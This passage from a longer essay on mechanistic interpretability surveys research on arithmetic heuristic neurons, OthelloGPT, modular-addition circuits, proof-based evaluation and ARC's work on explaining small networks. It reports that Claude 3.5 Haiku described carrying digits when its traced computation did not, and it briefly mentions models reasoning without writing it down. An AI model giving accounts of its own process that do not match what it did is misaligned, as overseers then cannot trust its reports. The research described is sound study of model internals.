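Disabling neurons provides stronger evidence, because a label that fits a neuron only by chance should not predict which problems the model will then get wrong. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set all the matching neurons to zero. They then tested the model on 100 problems that met the heuristic's condition and 100 that did not, all of which the intact model had solved. The table gives the average accuracy over all heuristics.

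| Operation | Problems that meet the condition | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

In every row, accuracy falls more on the problems where the labels predict a loss. The difference is 30 points for addition but only 9 for multiplication, so the labels describe the multiplication neurons less well. Accuracy on the other problems also falls by about a tenth, which suggests that many neurons do more than their labels describe.

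Without the heuristic, the model still solves more than half of the problems that meet the condition. This is partly because several other heuristics support the same answer, and partly because many neurons fail to respond to some of the problems that their rule should cover. In a further experiment, disabling neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

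The team also examined why the model makes mistakes, comparing 50 problems that it had solved with 50 that it had not. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the unsolved problems, so a shortage of applicable heuristics did not explain the errors. The relevant rules were present in both groups, but on the unsolved problems their total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly lower, and too weak to produce that answer.

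Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The heuristics appeared gradually, from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well. In every copy, disabling 25 of the relevant heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Nothing suggests that the heuristics replaced a tidier method the model had learned earlier. Heuristics also mattered in a larger model, as disabling them had a larger effect in Llama3-70B than in the much smaller Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

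### The same neurons in words and code

All of these problems were written in symbols. A rule that worked for "226 − 68 =" but not for a question about 226 apples would be very narrow. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) therefore tests three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied greatly with the form. Llama-3-8B solved 97 per cent of multiplications in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words.

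The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its measured performance when they left a shared set of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer intact and replaced the other late neurons with averages. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance, while disabling random sets of the same size had little effect.

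Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that the model solved in one format and failed in another. During the failed run, they replaced the activations of the shared neurons with those from the successful run. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications, while transferring the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of that circuit. However, the transferred activations came from late layers of a run that had already found the answer. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but does not explain why the failed run did not produce it.

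The three formats overlap more in which neurons they use than in what those neurons do. Using Nikankin and colleagues' classification, the researchers found that, on average across the four operations, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. Most of the others matched overlapping sets of types. A description of a neuron based only on arithmetic written in symbols may therefore need correcting for arithmetic written in words or code.

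### Shortcuts in long multiplication

Llama3-8B treats 226 as one token, whereas the arithmetic method children learn works on single digits. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) put spaces between the digits so that each would be a separate token. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits and write the product without intermediate steps. Both models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy in the middle of the longer products fell to about 10 per cent, no better than picking a digit at random.

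The middle digits of a product are harder to predict because they depend on more of the input digits. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9 = 72, while the 7 before it depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried over from 72. Deng and colleagues measured how often each small subset of the input digits is enough to give a particular output digit correctly. Small subsets predict the ends of a product well and the middle badly, and the models' accuracy followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the models learn the simplest shortcuts first and add more complicated ones only when training requires it, without learning the procedure for multiplication.

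This study did not examine the inside of the models, so its evidence is weaker than that of the patching experiments. A network that was learning the true procedure would probably also learn the middle digits last, because they require the most partial products and carries. The results do show that a model can produce correct digits at both ends of a number without reliably computing those in between. In another experiment, accuracy on multiplication rose from 73 per cent without intermediate steps to 98 per cent when the models learned to write out the steps of an ancient Egyptian method, which breaks the task into eight easier ones.

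### A board-game network with local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change sides. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. It receives only the names of the squares played so far. Even so, a simple classifier can determine from its sixth layer whether each square is empty, "mine" (held by the player whose turn it is) or "yours". If researchers alter this internal record of the board, the predicted moves change to match.

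In 2024 a group of researchers studied how OthelloGPT works out the board and found rules that each apply only to a small part of it. For example, if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is often correct, since a new disc tends to capture its neighbours. But the rule can also fire when the discs on B4 or C4 are not captured, and the network then needs more layers to reach the right state. OthelloGPT has separate neurons for separate squares, so the A4 rule does nothing for the same arrangement elsewhere, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it along every line of the board.

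The prediction of legal moves also depends on many local detectors. In total, 1,036 arrangements of discs can make some move legal. The group found 610 neurons that each detected one or more of these arrangements almost without error on 60,000 board positions. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered about three quarters of the arrangements. Disabling one in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average, which suggests that other components supported the same move. Disabling one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent, apparently because these neurons lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because a corner can never be legal in the first few moves.

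Rules that partly cancel one another usually produce the right result, but not always. About one in 10,000 of OthelloGPT's top predictions is an illegal move, whereas a short program that applied the rules of Othello would never make one. The group thought a bag of heuristics best explained their findings, although they could not rule out that the network also contains a compact procedure. Nikankin and colleagues consider arithmetic the more surprising case. They argue that heuristics may be enough to pick legal moves on a small board, but that no single heuristic is likely to cover every possible result of a calculation.

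### Why a transformer may have no tidier method

Other researchers replied that the apparent disorder may result from the architecture. The obvious way to work out an Othello position is to replay the game, which takes up to 60 steps, each starting from the board the previous one produced. OthelloGPT has only eight layers. If it finishes computing the board after move 20 in the sixth layer, the calculation for move 21 can't use that result until the seventh, so it can't also finish in the sixth. The network therefore has to work with unfinished estimates of earlier positions, and rules that are probably right are a sensible way to use them.

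Circuit theory has an exact example of the same effect. People add long numbers column by column because each column needs the carry from the one before. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can't work through the columns one at a time, so it checks all possible sources of each carry at once. In binary numbers, a column receives a carry if some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. Adding two eight-digit binary numbers this way takes 36 separate checks.

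Finding many small rules in a network does not prove that there is no compact rule. The circuit with these 36 checks is always correct, and one sentence is enough to describe all its checks for numbers of any length. Yet someone who discovered the checks one at a time inside a network might well describe them as a bag of heuristics.

The rules in OthelloGPT and Llama3-8B are less regular than that. Some fire when they should not, some fail to fire when they should, and both networks make errors. This is evidence against a single exact rule that generates all of these rules, but training could still have imperfectly reproduced a compact rule.

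### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar result in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers there studied how the model added 36 and 59, using a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The method trains a more readable substitute for the network's MLPs, then traces how the substitute's units influence one another on a given input.

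The trace showed two main paths. On one, units that respond to a number near 36 and another near 60 activate a unit for sums near 92, which gives the approximate size of the answer. On the other, units for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a unit for sums ending in 5, which gives the last digit. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. This resembles the combination of range and last-digit rules in Llama3-8B, even though a different team studied that model with a different method.

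Some of these small rules are used in many settings, even though each computes something narrow. The unit for adding a 6 and a 9, for example, is also active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

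When the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace contained no such steps. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do sums directly, without such guidance. The reply is readable and consistent with the answer, but it does not describe how the model produced that answer, so it does not count as a recovered rule.

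The trace is also incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short inputs, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Understanding the circuit for an input of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all add using the same compact method. In their account, the models represent a number by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The size scale and the circles together form a generalised *helix*.

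On a clock of this kind, adding numbers means adding angles. On the circle with a period of 10, the number 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Their total is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The position at 180 degrees is that of 5, the last digit of the sum. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees is the position of 95. Other researchers had already proposed this method, called the Clock algorithm, for small networks trained on modular addition.

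Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea in GPT-J by patching. They took a problem such as a′ + b and replaced the network's representation of a′ with that of a different number, a. Inserting the full representation of a raised the logit of the new correct answer, a + b, by 8.34 at the most effective layer. A version built from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, and one built with a general-purpose compression method raised it by 6.13. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

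The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, though they suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. On three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general compression method. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

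The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 responds once every 10 units, so it fits either a last-digit heuristic or a clock with a period of 10. Commenting on earlier work on periodic features, Nikankin and colleagues accept that these features are important but consider them only part of the mechanism. The teams also set different problems. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's additions, which used numbers below 100 and included instructions, but only 23 per cent of Nikankin and colleagues' additions, which used numbers up to 300 and had no instructions.

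The accounts differ in whether one formula generates the neurons or each neuron needs its own entry in a list. Kantamneni and Tegmark have a common formula, a sum of waves with the four periods, and their fitted version of the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J preserved about 75 per cent of the real neurons' performance. But the formula has 27 adjustable constants that take different values for each neuron, or about 124,000 values in all. The clock describes the method compactly and makes the neurons much less mysterious, but it does not yet give a compact account of what GPT-J will answer, including the sums it gets wrong.

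### What counts as a heuristic

Some researchers have generalized from these findings, hypothesizing that everything a neural network does is a composition of heuristics. Critics object that this hypothesis rules nothing out. If a heuristic is any simple function that a network has learned, and a network can contain as many as necessary, then every possible network is a bag of heuristics, including one that carries out a perfect algorithm. Similarly, a computer chip consists entirely of simple logic gates, but knowing this doesn't reveal what program the chip is running.

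An experiment with GPT-4 shows the problem with defining "heuristic" loosely. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in ordinary text, and GPT-4 decoded it unusually well, as expected if it had learned special rules for frequent cases. But when it wrote out its steps, it also did better on short shifts than on long ones, which looks more like a real procedure with an occasional error at each step. A defender of the hypothesis replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving a letter by one place and a limited ability to repeat it. Under that definition, a procedure is also a heuristic, so the two explanations are no longer alternatives.

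Supporters of the hypothesis concede that its broadest form cannot be disproved, but they defend the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the parts. One critic suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, for example that each heuristic should depend on fewer than five others and pass on no more than 30 bits of information. Nobody has shown that a large network satisfies such limits.

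The objection is much weaker against the arithmetic experiments, because Nikankin and colleagues specified their types of heuristic before the tests and predicted which problems the model would do worse on without them. Those predictions could have failed, and the ones for multiplication came fairly close.

### Readable rules and unreadable totals

The rule "subtract the second number from the first" is easy to follow and matches the output of Llama3-8B on 96 per cent of subtraction problems. However, it does not describe how the model works, and a reader cannot use it to identify the problems the model gets wrong or to predict its wrong answers. The heuristics are closer to the mechanism, and most of them are just as easy to read. For example, a reader needs no training in mathematics to understand "raise the logits of results between 150 and 180".

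The labels don't give a person enough information to work out the model's answer. They describe when neurons should respond, but not how strongly each one responds to 226 and 68, or how much it then adds to the scores for 158 and 168. With 3,200 neurons and 1,000 possible answers, there are 3.2 million such contributions for a single problem. The labels can't replace these numbers, because the problems the model failed had, on average, more heuristics supporting the right answer than the ones it solved. A person who counted those heuristics would therefore tend to expect success on the wrong problems.

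An engineer can still use the labels to predict which kinds of problem the model will get wrong more often if certain neurons stop working. The labels also explain why the model can be wrong by exactly ten or twenty, which happens when the last-digit rules prevail and the range rules are too weak. But to find out whether a particular answer will be wrong, the engineer has to add up the contributions, which means repeating the network's own arithmetic.

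## Which networks have been fully explained

Some small networks compute with a procedure that fits on one line. These cases are the best argument for continuing to look for rules that explain networks, but so far they don't extend to much larger ones. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a strict standard of full understanding, which its researchers have more or less met for a network with 32 parameters but failed to meet for one with 432.

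### Addition on a clock face

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda said such work aims to find the algorithms a network uses to turn inputs into intermediate results and then into an output. He called this an extremely high standard.

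The team trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the answers to those pairs, and only after thousands more training steps did it also get the other pairs right. By then it was scoring each possible answer c with a sum of waves of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/p

Each wave has its own frequency, a whole number k. A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every wave peaks at the right answer.

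Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the sum is 9 and the answer is 2. The table shows the scores from two waves.

| Candidate c | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Each wave gives 2 the highest score, but the runners-up differ between waves, so adding the waves together widens 2's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With p = 113, a single wave would give the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five waves.

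The network doesn't need to compute 9 along the way, because it uses the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models. With k = 1 and p = 7, the number 5 lies at 257 degrees on the circle and 4 lies at 206 degrees. The network combines their cosines and sines with the identity for cos(a + b) that those researchers suspected in GPT-J, and with a matching one for sines:

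sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, the results are −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 103 degrees, which is the position of 2. Comparing this position with each candidate's, using a third identity of the same kind, produces the scores in the table.

A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. When the team removed those five frequencies from the logits, the network failed, but removing all the others did no harm. The explanation therefore comes close to meeting all three demands on a recovered rule: a person can follow it, it matches the outputs, and experiments on the network's internal values support it.

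### A second procedure for the same sums

Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition learn what the team called the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, that point lies at about 231 degrees. Doubling the angle gives one full turn plus about 103 degrees, which is the position of 2.

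The halfway points of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and these lines cut the disc into slices. But the points on each line lie at different distances from the centre. The point for 5 and 4 is at 0.90 of the circle's radius, while the point for 6 and 3, which have the same sum, is at 0.22. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm with this one frequency would give the right answer a much lower score for 6 and 3 than for 5 and 4. The Clock algorithm gives the two pairs identical scores.

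Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. Small changes in the architecture or random starting weights could change which procedure a network learned, and some networks ran several procedures side by side. As with Quine's two grammars, no one could tell from the final answers alone which procedure a network used. An explanation correct for one trained network may be false for another with the same accuracy.

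Researchers may be unable to read a short rule from a network even when a short rule produced its training data. Stephen Casper trained a transformer on labels from a secret function and challenged others to identify the function. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took on the challenge but never found pseudocode for the function. They instead made a strong case that finding it would not be tractable, and Casper marked the problem as solved with an asterisk.

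### Looking ahead in chess

Modular addition is an artificial task, and a large network trained on a harder one might contain no procedure of this kind. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found some evidence of such a procedure in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible continuations. The researchers turned the search off and examined how the network alone chooses a move in a single pass.

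A chess player looks ahead by considering a move, the opponent's reply and the move that follows. A network could also play well by matching the position to familiar patterns, without representing any later move. To distinguish the two, the team used activation patching on difficult puzzles, replacing the network's internal values for one square at a time with values from a slightly altered position. Replacing the values for the square Leela should move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. A simple classifier could also predict that later move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy.

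The network thus represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which is more like a general procedure than a collection of separate reactions to patterns. However, the team selected puzzles with a single best continuation that the network finds, so the result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The result also identifies only one part of the computation, which isn't enough to predict which move Leela will choose.

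### The length of a proof as a measure

The 95 per cent figure for the modular addition network doesn't show whether the missing 5 per cent matters. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed testing explanations more strictly, by turning them into mathematical proofs that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A better understanding should allow a shorter proof.

Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works. To shorten it, the researchers used their knowledge that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number that receives the most attention.

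Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) contain code for one such shortcut. For each combination of a final number, a largest number and a smaller number, the code calculates the least attention that the largest number can receive under any ordering of the sequence. If this minimum is enough to produce the right output, the proof covers all sequences with that combination at once. There are about 262,000 such combinations, compared with 16.8 million sequences.

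Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations of it led to better guarantees. But shorter proofs tended to guarantee less. A trained network's weights contain many small deviations from the clean procedure, with no pattern that a proof could exploit. A short proof has to assume that they all push the output in the wrong direction, although in practice they mostly cancel out.

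The method can expose gaps in an explanation that seems complete. Two groups had published different explanations of how small networks combine permutations, a task similar to modular addition. Wilson Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanation led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. With a more complete explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their networks, and the proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input. For the other networks, either the explanation was still missing something or the networks deviated from it too much.

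### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC counts a *mechanistic estimate* of a network's performance as an explanation and does not ask for a proof. To make such an estimate, a researcher deduces the network's accuracy from its weights rather than inferring it from test runs.

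ARC judges such an estimate in two ways. The easier test compares its error with that of random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and uses the same amount of computation. The harder test, called surprise accounting, counts in bits the facts about the weights that a researcher had to check for the explanation and could not have predicted, then adds any surprise that remains about the accuracy. By this test, a researcher fully understands the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Roughly, training that finds weights as rare as one random setting in 2⁴⁰ has used 40 bits.

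ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. It has two neurons, A and B. After the network has read the numbers x₀ and x₁, they hold

A = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

B = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

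The first position's score is A − B, and the second's is B − A. If the numbers are 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the first position, which holds the smaller number, scores 2 and the second scores −2.

The trained network's weights have the same signs, but their sizes don't match as neatly. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and change between six wedge-shaped regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the cases where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. There, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when x₀ and x₁ are extremely close. ARC used a handful of arithmetic operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very near the measured rate. Estimating it by random sampling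 would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 accounts for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4 bits, and finding that they agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions adds 22. ARC did not measure the optimisation directly, but it considers it plausible that training needed about as many bits to find these weights, and is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

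The standard also concerns overall accuracy, which is a separate question from what rule produced a single decision. One analysis answers both questions for the ten-parameter network. In a larger network, an estimate could be excellent and still not give a person a usable explanation of a single output.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works only for the smallest networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights. ARC also studied a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It reduced the work by treating parts of this network as approximately symmetrical, and the resulting estimate roughly matched random sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the first network.

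The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Two of its neurons, numbered 2 and 4, track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2's value becomes the sum of the two neurons' previous values. Neuron 4's value becomes the newest number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the list begins with 3, 7 and 5, their values change as follows.

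| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. Three more neurons use these two to compute the largest number when one recent entry is left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest entry gives the second-largest.

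ARC could describe these five neurons because they have few strong connections to the others. Most of the remaining 11 have many such connections. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The hand-built network is therefore readable and more accurate, but it does not explain the trained network. ARC also had no way to track how the small errors in its descriptions add up, so it could not use its partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches random sampling on this network, and would consider that a major breakthrough.

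At least two readers attempted the challenge. One described four of the neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in those neurons, but closer to 95 per cent for some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

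The other, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy. Keane simplified the problem by setting every number except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100 per cent. In this setting, the final values of the neurons move along a spiral as the position of the second-largest number changes, with a smaller correction that depends on which of the two numbers came first. ARC replied that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in test runs. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once these are known, the rest of the calculation is linear and can be combined into a single operation, but that operation is different for each of the 90 ordered pairs of the ten positions. Because the network makes no mistakes on the simplified lists, studying them can't show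 why it is wrong on nearly 5 per cent of ordinary ones.

### Why a striking regularity should have a reason

ARC continues despite these difficulties because it believes that the explanations exist. This belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even though nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often. A trained network's low error is similar, because a network with random weights would almost never have it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture.

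The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into another string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. Suppose the strings have 30 bits. About a million of them end in ten zeros. In a random reversible circuit, each of these has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits nevertheless have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

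According to the conjecture, every circuit with this property has it for a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. The program's running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

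ARC chose this odd property because simpler ones made the conjecture trivial. If the property were that a circuit always outputs 1, a checking program could run the circuit on a few random inputs and would need no explanation. If the figure were 100 per cent instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. With 99 per cent, the advice can be a fact that makes the property much less surprising without proving it, such as that the circuit leaves a third of the bits unchanged. Some circuits with that feature lack the property.

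The conjecture is unproven, and ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Some circuit might have the property by pure chance, and nobody could rule this out. The conjecture could also be true for an unsatisfying reason, because it doesn't require the advice to describe how the circuit works. Even if true, it would only indirectly support a claim about trained networks, because it is about circuits. ARC says it might lose faith in the idea that networks are explainable if the conjecture turned out to be false.

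### Explanations that no person could read

ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies the same idea to neural networks. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is then V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. The *matching sampling principle* states that every type of network has a mechanistic estimation method that does at least as well in about the same time, if the method is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of parameters.

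Such a method would help most with rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A tester who waited to see a catastrophe would need around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

A person can understand that structure, but ARC expects most structure in real networks to be far too complicated for that. It wants to write explanations in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and says such an explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". The principle could therefore be true of every network without making any less opaque.

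ARC has made progress with networks whose weights are random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, from layer to layer without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes achieved the same error as random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC has since opened a contest to improve these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. But the method relies on the fact that random networks have no learned structure to explain. In a trained network, the correlations that the method ignores can become important.

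In June 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The term "mechanistic" also has no formal definition. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that efficient analysis reveals only its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC's answer is to build the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears.

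Networks also learn brute facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", which no analysis of the weights could derive. Critics worry that if researchers can assume such facts in an explanation, they could also assume that "the model behaves well when asked to" and leave out what matters most. ARC now wants to learn facts about the inputs from data, prefer simple facts to complicated ones, and deduce everything else from the weights. The ARC researcher acknowledged that the organization had spent very little time on this part of the plan.

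### The bet that people can understand the result

Researchers who want to read networks themselves need a stronger assumption. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new inputs. They argue that reverse-engineering networks can't succeed unless the conjecture is true.

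One account starts from the regularities that any network needs to handle new inputs, which an explanation can capture. On this account, an explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer. By this standard, the Clock algorithm is a false explanation of a Pizza network, even though the two give the same answer for every input.

This argument supports the claim that structure exists better than the claim that people can understand it, because a compressed description is not necessarily easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. A field's need for an assumption is also not evidence that the assumption is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit the principle to algorithms that generalise, and accept that networks may also memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics. Without an independent test of which parts generalise, a defender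 could exclude any part that nobody manages to understand. ARC does not consider it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter, so it rejects the assumption for safety work.

The optimists have new evidence that the parts of large networks can be understood. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, revisits the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

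*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons in language models are useful in practice. Neurons selected by what activates them and what they add to the output generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. This makes it more likely that people can learn what the parts of a large network do. But although most of the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B were also readable, the model's answers still depended on totals that nobody could work out from the neurons' labels.

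Two leading research teams have put less effort into complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct practical value. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgent safety work, including investigating misbehaviour by deployed models and addressing the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

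## Fitting readable rules to a trained network

A researcher who can't read a rule from a network's weights can still try to fit one to its outputs, a procedure called *rule extraction*. For the lender's network, this would mean feeding in thousands of real or invented applicants, recording the decisions, and training a decision tree to reproduce them. The tree puts each applicant through a series of simple comparisons, such as whether debt exceeds 12, that ends in a decision. The comparisons along one path form a rule, and the whole tree is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described an early general version of rule extraction in the 1990s. Their program, TREPAN, works on any model that can be queried, and it generates new cases when it has too few real ones to choose the next comparison.

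### Fidelity, coverage and size

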